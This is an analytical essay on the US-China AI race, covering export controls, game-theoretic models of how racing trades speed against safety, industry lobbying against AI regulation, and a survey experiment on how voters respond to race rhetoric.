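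### Whether talk can start the race it describes

Arbel and Tokson call the race metaphor a possible "hyperstition", or self-fulfilling prophecy. For this to have happened with AGI, the rhetoric must have changed what American officials did, and China must have responded to their actions by racing to build AGI. American controls on chip exports are the best available test because they are the most forceful action the US government has taken in the name of the race.

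Arms-race rhetoric plausibly contributed to US export controls, but the link is loose. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release and well before most of the public speeches. It tightened the rules over the next two years. *Transformer* traces the policy partly to officials who believed that a lead in AGI would be decisive. They had come to this theory, which was shared among specialists, through research institutes and government commissions. They also had the ordinary military goal of keeping American technology out of Chinese weapons.

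China's reaction is much better documented. Chan says that the controls of 2022 and 2023, together with earlier ones under the first Trump administration, "sent shockwaves" through the Chinese state and led it to put chip self-sufficiency first. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023. By 2025 Chinese companies had nearly 41%, and about half of that share came from Huawei. The latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" against the controls. Gul says that Meituan has trained a competitive model, LongCat 2.0, entirely on Chinese chips.

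The controls may have changed Chinese software as well. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often programmers made their own working copies of open language-model projects in the weeks around major American policy decisions. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones, and the difference was largest around export controls. After 2022 Chinese researchers also turned more toward methods that save compute. The study shows an association, and other events in the same weeks could explain some of it. China had promoted open-source software since at least 2015 and had been trying to build its own chip industry for decades, so the controls seem to have sped up efforts already under way.

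This is a real security dilemma, and each side can now point to the other's behavior as a reason to go further. Chan thinks the controls partly achieved their purpose by slowing Chinese AI in the near term, but that they may have strengthened China's chip industry in the long run.

China has not joined the race to AGI that American rhetoric described. It has accelerated chip production, but its laboratories have responded to the shortage of compute with efficient, open models, and its government still talks about AI mainly as a tool for industry. Rendall and colleagues do not think Beijing is racing to superintelligence yet, but they warn that it might feel forced to if the race story takes hold. The chip program makes that warning more serious. At present, a shortage of compute would hold China back even if its leaders wanted to race. If the program succeeds, they will be able to choose,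 and their beliefs about American intentions will matter much more.

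## How belief in a close race changes the choice between speed and safety

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how much a developer might cut its precautions because it believes a rival is close, and when this effect disappears. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple race between teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI.

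### A leader and a follower

Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster).

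Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by reducing its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, the leader wins and the follower can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if

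s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake. It chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, or complete safety if the lead is at least e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. When the lead is smaller than e, the risk of disaster is 1 − Δ/e, which rises as the lead shrinks. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model, calls the process a race to the bottom on safety.

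For example, with an enmity of 1 and a true lead of 0.6, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40%. If speeches and briefings convince the leader that its lead is only 0.2, it cuts its safety to 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%. The extra risk gains it nothing, because at that safety level even a follower that took no precautions would finish 0.4 behind.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams with public information know the true lead, so a leader that misjudges its lead is an extension of their model. A leader can also overestimate its lead. If it believes its lead is 0.8, it chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the follower can then win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. The risk is again about 80%. The model therefore supports describing the race accurately, because understating how close a rival is can do as much harm as overstating it.

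These numbers are hard to apply to real companies because nobody knows how long full precautions would take. The model measures a lead in units of the whole advantage a team could gain by dropping every precaution. Epoch AI found that American models led Chinese ones by an average of seven months. If full precautions would take a year, that lead is about 0.6 units. If they would take three months, it is more than 2 units, and no Chinese developer could overtake even a completely safe American one.

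### How much the follower minds losing

Race rhetoric also describes defeat as a catastrophe, which in the model means higher enmity (e). With the lead still at 0.6, an enmity of 0.6 lets the leader be completely safe. At 0.8 the risk of disaster is 25%, and at 1 it is 40%. Doubling the enmity has the same effect on risk as halving the lead, because the risk depends only on the ratio of the two.

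Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the follower's enmity. American speeches that only make Americans more afraid of a Chinese victory therefore do not change how cautious an American leader can be without falling behind, but speeches that make Chinese officials more afraid of an American victory do, because a frightened follower will accept more risk to get ahead. The White House plan's line about global dominance, which troubled the participant at the Shanghai meeting, is an example of rhetoric that can frighten the follower.

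With several rivals, the leader has to keep its safety below Δ/e for each of them. Suppose full precautions take a year and another American company, with an enmity of 0.5, is one month behind. The leader's safety limit is then about 0.17. If its only rival were a Chinese company seven months behind, with an enmity of 1, the limit would be 0.58. With both rivals, the limit would stay at about 0.17 even if speeches convinced the leader that the Chinese company was half as far behind, because the American company would still impose the lower limit.

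This is a serious problem for the claim that talk about China makes American companies careless. The claim is more plausible for governments. A rule requiring a month of testing would delay all American developers equally, so an official deciding whether to impose it can ignore their race with each other and focus on how far ahead or behind China is.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about teams' capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows any team's capability, including its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know everything. A team that knows nothing can expect only a small benefit from reducing safety, while a team that can see a rival just ahead knows that a small reduction will decide the race.

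More information sometimes reduces the risk. If capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5 and enmity is also 0.5, the risk is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know everyone's. Capability then matters little compared with risk-taking, and a weak team that doesn't know its rivals' capabilities takes large risks. But the risk is still lowest, at 50%, when no team knows any capability, even its own, and public rankings have moved AI developers far from that condition.

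### Whether racing is in anyone's interest

This assumes that the teams are better off racing. Katja Grace, who had surveyed more than 550 AI researchers about the future of AI, disputed this in "AI Is Not an Arms Race", a 2023 essay in TIME. In a classic arms race, she wrote, both sides spend money on weapons and neither gains an advantage, but a side that stops spending loses. Still, one side could get ahead and win. With AI, "the winner may be advanced AI itself", so even the team that finishes first can lose by rushing.

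Grace compares AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that someone else might sprint, and that he could sprint more carefully himself.

A classic arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, gives a nuclear example. Building weapons lowers a country's payoff by 1, and a country that has them alone can take 2 from its opponent. A country therefore gains 1 if it builds alone, loses 2 if only its opponent builds, and loses 1 if both build.

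The essay then adds a chance p that a powerful AI causes a disaster. Let W be the value of winning and D the size of the loss in a disaster, and count a world where nobody builds the AI as zero. Racing against a rival that holds back is worth (1 − p)W − pD, which is positive only if

p < W/(W + D).

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, racing stops being attractive once the risk of disaster passes 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%. The limit reaches 50% only for someone who thinks a disaster is no worse than winning is good.

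The table applies this to an illustrative case in which the payoff is 10 for winning, −10 for losing to a safe rival and −90 for a disaster. If both sides race, each has an even chance of finishing first. The numbers in the table are payoffs to country A.

| Game | Neither races | Only A races | Only B races | Both race | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic arms race | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 | Race, whatever B does |
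| AI with a 5% risk of disaster | 0 | 5 | −14 | −4.5 | Race, whatever B does |
| AI with a 20% risk | 0 | −10 | −26 | −18 | Do what B does |
| AI with a 20% risk, or 40% if both race | 0 | −10 | −26 | −36 | Hold back, whatever B does |

With a risk of 5%, the people who call AI an arms race are right about the incentives. At 20%, the game becomes a coordination problem, in which each side wants to match the other's choice to race or hold back. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma and think it describes superintelligence better than a prisoner's dilemma does. They point out that the belief behind the race, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, also implies that racing for it is extremely dangerous.

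Grace's strongest case is in the last row, where A should hold back even if B races. This holds only if a second racer makes disaster much more likely, perhaps because both sides then hurry or the loser's AI can also escape control. In this illustration, joining the race stops being worthwhile if it raises the risk from 20% to more than about 29%.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that players race however large the catastrophe is, because a loss they all share cancels out of their decisions. In the 20% row, when B races, A loses an expected 18 to disaster whether or not it races, so A's choice depends only on the chance of winning. The loss does not cancel when B holds back, because A can then avoid the disaster altogether by also holding back. The argument therefore works for a player who is sure that somebody will race anyway,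 but is much weaker for one who is not.

The two sides may also face different payoffs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives each country its own threshold, which depends on the gap in capability and how much harm a catastrophe would do. A country above its threshold does best to pause. Agreement is easiest when both countries are above their thresholds, and hardest when one fears a rival's first-mover advantage more than it fears a catastrophe.

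*Against racing to AGI* starts with a prisoner's dilemma and then changes the payoffs. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Then they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because even the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. With both changes, a country whose rival holds back gets 3 whether it races or not, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

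On these numbers, though, racing is never the worse choice. If the rival holds back, racing and holding back score the same. If the rival races, racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0, so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race. The case against racing has to rest on considerations the table leaves out. One is that racing makes a rival more likely to race. Another, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention in a footnote and then set aside, is that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance. If so, letting the rival race alone could be better than racing too.

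Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that speed and safety conflict even if nobody deliberately cuts the safety budget. If racing doubles the pace of AI development, researchers have only half as long to use each generation of models for safety research. Much of that research tests models for dangerous behavior, and the tests are of little use if a developer cannot stop when a model fails them. Supporters of racing answer that researchers need strong models to learn how to align them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of technical work, but say that better models do not make laws and international agreements easier to write.

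#### If the rival's AI is safe

The natural reply to Grace is that a rival's AI might be perfectly aligned and still be a disaster for the loser, because its owner may want to rule everyone else. On this view, losing to a safe rival is as bad as extinction, with a payoff of −90. A's payoff when only B races then falls to −90, while a mutual race is worth −50 at a 20% risk and −60 even at a 40% risk, so A should race whenever B does. This reply defeats the strongest form of Grace's argument.

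A higher penalty for losing means that mutual restraint takes more trust, but it does not turn the coordination problem back into a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A is still 10 worse off racing than holding back, because the penalty for losing does not enter that comparison. When the penalty is 10, A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that B will do the same. When the penalty is 90, A needs to be at least 80% sure. Rhetoric that makes defeat sound worse can therefore start a race without changing anyone's estimate of how close the rival is.

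The players may also have personal interests, so a head of state and a chief executive can have different stakes in the same race. Grace notes that it may not matter much to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors can gain fame and fortune. A commenter on the LessWrong essay adds that for a leader who expects AI to cure aging, building it quickly could mean living more or less forever instead of dying. Such a person might value winning enough to accept a risk well above 10%.

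### Watching a rival slow down

In the models discussed so far, each side makes one decision and cannot respond to the other's. Real developers can see a rival slow down and do the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. In the model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and there is no danger as long as the most advanced AI stays within what that knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, the risk of disaster rises or stays the same as AI gets further ahead of safety knowledge.

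Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of racing as a single hazard rate, λ. The firms' behavior depends on how λ compares with the profits from moving faster. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the top speed of AI progress.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot keep up an agreement to stay within the safe limit.
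- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable. Pacing here means advancing no faster than safety knowledge allows.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and constant racing is not.

In the middle range, the same two firms with the same technology can end up racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. That difference of only 1.5% is enough to make the firm race. If the rival would also slow down once it caught up, the leader would do better by slowing down.

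Faster safety progress and more patient firms make pacing easier but do not guarantee it. In the version where risk rises in proportion to the gap, racing can remain stable even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as AI.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Suppose a firm learns what its rival has built only when the rival releases it six months later, and safety knowledge advances at half the top speed of AI. A firm that secretly races can gain a lead worth three months of racing before its rival finds out, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then starts racing too. For much of the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. They suggest that developers could shorten it by letting outside evaluators track their internal models.

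This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about too much information, because the two models give information different uses. Teams that choose their safety level once can use it only to calculate how much safety they need to give up, while firms that interact repeatedly can use it to check that a rival is keeping its word. A ranking that shows who is ahead this week probably helps more with the calculation than with the checking, since it covers models companies have already released.

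Trust matters even when firms want the same thing. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and model a race in which each firm can stop permanently but suspects that the other might be a "crazy type" that never stops.

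If trust is low, every stable outcome is a race that ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms almost never race forever. "China will never slow down" is a claim that the rival is the crazy type, and in these models it is the most dangerous claim in race rhetoric. A firm that believes this claim will not stop racing, and its refusal looks to the other firm like evidence that it is crazy too.

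*Racing to Ruin* finds that at intermediate levels of trust, a modest improvement in monitoring can eliminate the outcome in which both firms stop early. If each firm can quickly find out whether its rival has stopped, each may wait for the other to go first. The early-stopping outcome returns only when detection becomes fast enough.

### The number of competitors and the size of the prize

Beliefs about a close race do more harm when more teams compete, because the top two teams are then likely to be closer in capability. In the model from Armstrong and colleagues, with public information, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, going from two teams to five raises the average risk of disaster from 67% to 83%.

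Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar effect when firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms moves resources toward speed. Once the number of firms passes a threshold, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

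This may explain why some company leaders warn about AI while spending billions on building it. They may sincerely want a rule that slows everyone, because they would fall behind if they slowed down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but that the effect on risk depends on how many firms there are. With few competitors, extra resources such as compute can make the outcome safer because firms put some of them into safety.

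*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed numbers. In its model, three companies decide what share of their compute to spend on making models more capable during a "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from automating the work of machine learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. When the companies race, they spend 50% of their compute on this research, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint profits, they would spend 0.06%, the takeoff would last 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be 6%.

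Gan explains the difference by asking how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a company accepts it. For a racing company, the threshold is 8.3% of accumulated hazard, a measure of total danger that differs slightly from a probability. Impatience for profits accounts for 0.25 percentage points, and another 0.50 arises because each of the three companies counts only a third of the danger it creates. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for commercial leadership. Companies acting together would accept the delay at 0.25%, since someone would gain that leadership in any case.

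The contest's share of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule depends on which cause Gan removes first. If Gan removes the contest first, 91% of the gap disappears. If Gan first makes companies count all the danger they create, only 39% of the gap is left for the contest to explain. The average is 65%. With a starting risk of 25% instead of 75%, the figures are 69%, 20% and 44%. Competition makes each company keener to hurry, and the fact that others bear most of the danger multiplies that effect, so there is no unique way to divide the gap between the two causes.

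Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The 75% figure is a judgment from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model shows which changes would matter if the scenario were roughly right, but because it rests on these inputs, it does not measure how dangerous competition is.

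In the baseline version of Gan's model, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of winning the prize against a rival by 2.5. If being early mattered half as much, the companies would spend only 8% of their compute on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. If it mattered twice as much, they would spend 95%, the most the model allows, and the probability would rise to 81%. Companies act on what they believe about the prize, so persuading them that "whoever wins AI wins" could have the same effect as increasing the advantage of being early.

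Safety spending lowers the risk less than one might expect while the contest continues. If a rule forced every company to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the companies would raise capability research to 75% and the risk would fall only to 54%. If one company alone adopted the cautious 0.06%, its rivals would slow from 50% to 35%, but the risk would still be 57%. The race would slow to the level of the common rule if every company published all its research immediately, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals also read what they publish.

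### From beliefs to speeches

None of these models includes public rhetoric. They start with beliefs about the lead, the prize or the rival's willingness to stop, so anyone who blames rhetoric has to show that it changes decision-makers' beliefs about these things. Rhetoric seems unlikely to do this to company leaders, who see their own unreleased models and can test a competitor's on the day it comes out. It more plausibly influences politicians and officials, who depend on briefings, often from the companies themselves. But they can be skeptical too, like the official who dismissed Altman's 2017 warning as a sales pitch.

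In the models, a company or a country is also a single actor with one set of goals, and in most of them safety work only slows development. In practice, some safety work improves the product, for example by making an AI agent less likely to delete a customer's files. A developer that feared a rival might do more of this work. The trade-off between safety and speed is more realistic for long tests before a release and for research that will help only with future AI systems, so fear of a rival would probably harm these most.

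In a coordination problem, public statements can also move rivals toward restraint. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026 and his competitors publicly agreed, each gave the others some reason to expect that they would not be slowing down alone. But such statements are weak evidence of what a company will do. In the 20% row of the table, a country that races loses 18 if its rival races too and only 10 if the rival holds back, so it has a reason to call for restraint even if it intends to race.

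## Race rhetoric in the fight over AI regulation

If race rhetoric changes decisions about AI, it probably does so mainly in politics. Critics say it weakens regulation, and companies have certainly used it to argue against rules. It is harder to show that any rule failed because of it, since the same companies also donate to campaigns, hire lobbyists and make ordinary arguments about cost.

### How companies have used the argument

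"When the Chips are Down" (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, April 2026), the paper behind Transformer's history of the race story, traces this lobbying. An early example comes from a Senate hearing on privacy in April 2018, held after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. His notes for the hearing, quoted in Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), described American technology companies as a "key asset for America" and said that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese ones. Companies were therefore using this argument before anyone proposed safety rules for the most powerful AI models.

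Opponents of AI regulation used race rhetoric in 2024 against California's SB 1047, the first American proposal to require developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to urge Californians to contact their legislators and to warn that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

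Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as its opponents wanted, but he may have done so for reasons other than competition with China. In his veto message, he objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. Opponents had also warned about lawsuits, harm to open-source software and companies leaving the state. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

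When the White House asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI sent a long list of requests in March 2025. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, with at least one in every policy proposal. OpenAI cited the race as a reason to build data centers faster, use more AI in government and let developers train on copyrighted works. It also argued that state AI laws could harm national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for federal preemption for the most advanced models, meaning a national law that overrides state laws.

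OpenAI's commercial interests explain its choice of requests better than competition with China does, since the company uses that competition to justify every one of them. Each request may still have some real connection to China. For instance, a Chinese developer that ignores American copyright has more text to train on. Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats.

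The same rhetoric can also support oversight. In its own submission, Anthropic endorsed the goal of American "dominance" in AI and asked the government to build "robust capabilities to rapidly assess any powerful AI system". Abiri quotes both passages.

Companies also took the argument to voters. In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television ads about the race with China. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, said a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would give China a chance to surge ahead. In August 2025 Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections). It raised over $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs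 of its own for state politics.

Some people who use this rhetoric question their opponents' loyalty more than their arguments. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at a 2026 event with two Chinese scientists, Kelly claimed that Chinese propaganda was trying to stop Americans from building data centers. He said lawmakers like Sanders who wanted more regulation were "walking right into it".

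By then American leaders had also taken the case against regulation abroad. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also said that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their armies and their surveillance, and cautioned European allies against partnering with them. Only the warning about authoritarian regimes depends on a rival, since a politician could make the argument about excessive regulation for an industry with no foreign competitors.

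### The moratorium on state AI laws

The argument faced its biggest test in Congress in May 2025, when House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a large budget bill. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" on May 8, where he said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, also said "we want to win against China". Sam Altman, a witness, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

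The House passed the bill on May 22 with the moratorium in it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take the moratorium out, and even Cruz voted with the majority.

The opposition was less solid than the vote suggests. Days earlier, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed on a five-year version. Blackburn then withdrew because she wanted states to keep protecting children and musicians until Congress had passed its own protections, and the measure collapsed. Her objection was not about whether there was an AI race, and neither was Dario Amodei's. He publicly opposed the moratorium even though he wanted to keep advanced chips from China.

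The moratorium failed even though it was linked to China, which by Samm Sacks's "open secret" should have been enough to get it through Washington. Leading members of both parties accepted that there was a race but disagreed about whether it justified this measure, and concerns about children and musicians mattered more.

The Trump administration kept trying to limit state regulation of AI. Its July 2025 plan discouraged state AI rules, and in December the president signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. By late October 2026, Colorado's AI law was the subject of a court fight and Congress had still not passed a comprehensive federal one, according to *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an explainer by unnamed editors at Addicting Info.

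Congress returned to preemption in June 2026 with a bipartisan draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft, the 269-page Great American AI Act, would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labor unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

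The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state safety rules for ten years and offered no federal ones in exchange. A year later, the sponsors of a much shorter freeze thought they had to offer audits, and that still wasn't enough. Race rhetoric had not become less common in the meantime. By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Congress was too divided to pass significant safety legislation before a major incident.

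### Whether dropping rules would help win the race

Most critics answer the China argument by disputing that there is a race. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts that there is one and asks whether deregulation would help to win it. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He argues that this belief makes sense only if three assumptions are all true.

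1. **A durable lead.** A country can turn a burst of speed into an advantage that rivals cannot quickly erase.
2. **Costly regulation.** Safety rules slow developers enough to matter in the race.
3. **A net security gain.** Being first makes a country safer, even after counting the dangers of building and releasing AI with little oversight.

#### The durable lead

Abiri concludes that even a large advantage in resources does not secure a lasting lead, because costs fall quickly and knowledge leaks. The evidence is mainly test scores. On Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two answers from unnamed models, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten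 times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion.

These figures come from an unusually good period for Chinese developers. By the end of 2024 the best models also scored near the maximum on MMLU, so their scores could hardly differ. The American lead grew again in late 2026, probably in part because of differences in compute.

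A short lead can also be used to argue against regulation. If American developers are only two months ahead, a rule that requires one month of testing uses up half their lead, so a supporter of deregulation could cite Abiri's own numbers to argue against any delay. Abiri would reply that two months of superiority are not worth a permanent increase in risk. The two sides would then disagree about what a country can do with a two-month lead, which benchmarks don't measure.

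#### The cost of regulation

Abiri argues that rules need not slow innovation, drawing mostly on evidence from other industries. After Congress let the US drug regulator charge companies fees and set deadlines for its reviews, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. Britain's financial regulator created a "sandbox" in which companies test new products under supervision. The sandbox cut the time to authorization by 40%, and companies that completed their tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. IBM reported that common standards for recording where data come from cut its clearance time for outside data by 58%.

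These examples show that good regulation is faster than bad regulation. The drug regulator became quicker, and the sandbox was quicker than the usual authorization process. Neither comparison shows what would have happened without rules, which is what opponents of AI regulation usually want to know. The British regulator also chose which companies took part, so some of them might have attracted more investment anyway. IBM's figures describe its own internal program. Abiri introduces one survey of investors as early evidence on AI regulation, but the survey covered digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

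He does acknowledge that badly designed rules are expensive. The US Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Ninety percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some mortgages and credit lines. Small companies suffer most because much of the cost of following a rule is the same regardless of company size. Lawmakers can limit this problem in AI by exempting small developers, as California did in SB 53.

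Conflicting state laws create a separate burden. A developer that releases one model nationwide must meet the strictest state's rule on every point, and may have to keep different records for different states. If two states have incompatible requirements, it has to build two versions or leave one of the markets. This is a good reason to replace fifty sets of rules with one national set, but the 2025 moratorium would have suspended the state rules without creating national ones.

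A rule's effect on a race also depends on whether it delays releases or slows research. Suppose American developers lead by seven months, the average Epoch AI measured. A month of required testing before each release would cut the lead to six months but no further, because developers can train their next model while they test the current one. A rule that slowed all their research by 10% would shrink the lead by 1.2 months every year and eliminate it in about six years. SB 1047's testing requirement would mostly have delayed releases, but opponents who warned that it would hand the lead to China were describing the effect of a rule that slows research.

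Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. Abiri reports that the process delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months. Later models often cleared it within weeks. The Chinese government dropped a plan to license all such systems in advance, and the remaining rules include a duty to uphold "core socialist values". Chinese developers therefore do carry a regulatory burden, but it differs from the one an American developer would face if it had to test for dangerous capabilities.

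#### The security gain

Abiri thinks racing without rules makes a country less safe at every stage. In the near term, adversaries get better tools for cyberattacks and disinformation. Later, models could help small groups make biological weapons. In the long run, developers could deploy AGI that nobody can control. He warns that if every country deregulates to get ahead, all of them become more vulnerable. He calls this "mutually assured deregulation".

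Defenders of the race make two replies. One is an old idea from international relations, that peace is more likely when one side is much stronger, because the stronger side does not need to fight and the weaker side would be foolish to. The other, made by the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American defense think tank, is that the United States enforces the agreements it signs, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own members ignored them. NIPP compares this to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet behavior under nuclear arms control. It adds that China gains whenever everyone else slows down, because China is behind.

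NIPP's reply is strongest against international limits that inspectors cannot verify, and much weaker against domestic rules that help even if China ignores them. For example, a law that makes DNA suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences protects Americans from a terrorist whether he got his instructions from an American or a Chinese model, and it doesn't slow any AI developer. The reply is stronger against rules that apply only to American models, because anyone can download a capable Chinese model a few months later.

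The Regulation Sacrifice fails as a general principle, since some rules barely slow development and others reduce dangers that a lead in the race would not remove. But Abiri attacks an extreme version of the view. A moderate opponent of regulation can reject the principle and still argue that a particular rule would do more harm than good.

### What voters think

In January 2019 the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford, published an experiment on how Americans respond to talk of an arms race. It had 2,000 respondents, according to GovAI's *Additional data analysis results*. All of them first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. One group read nothing more. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains, each of the other three read a short news article with a different message:

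- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

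On average, respondents weakly agreed with both cooperation and more military investment. Their answers on the two were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), so most did not see them as alternatives. The nationalist message changed little. Only the warning that quoted Musk had a clear effect, which GovAI reports as a 27% drop in agreement with more military investment. The Hawking message warned of the same war but had no such effect, so the result may have depended on the speaker or the exact wording.

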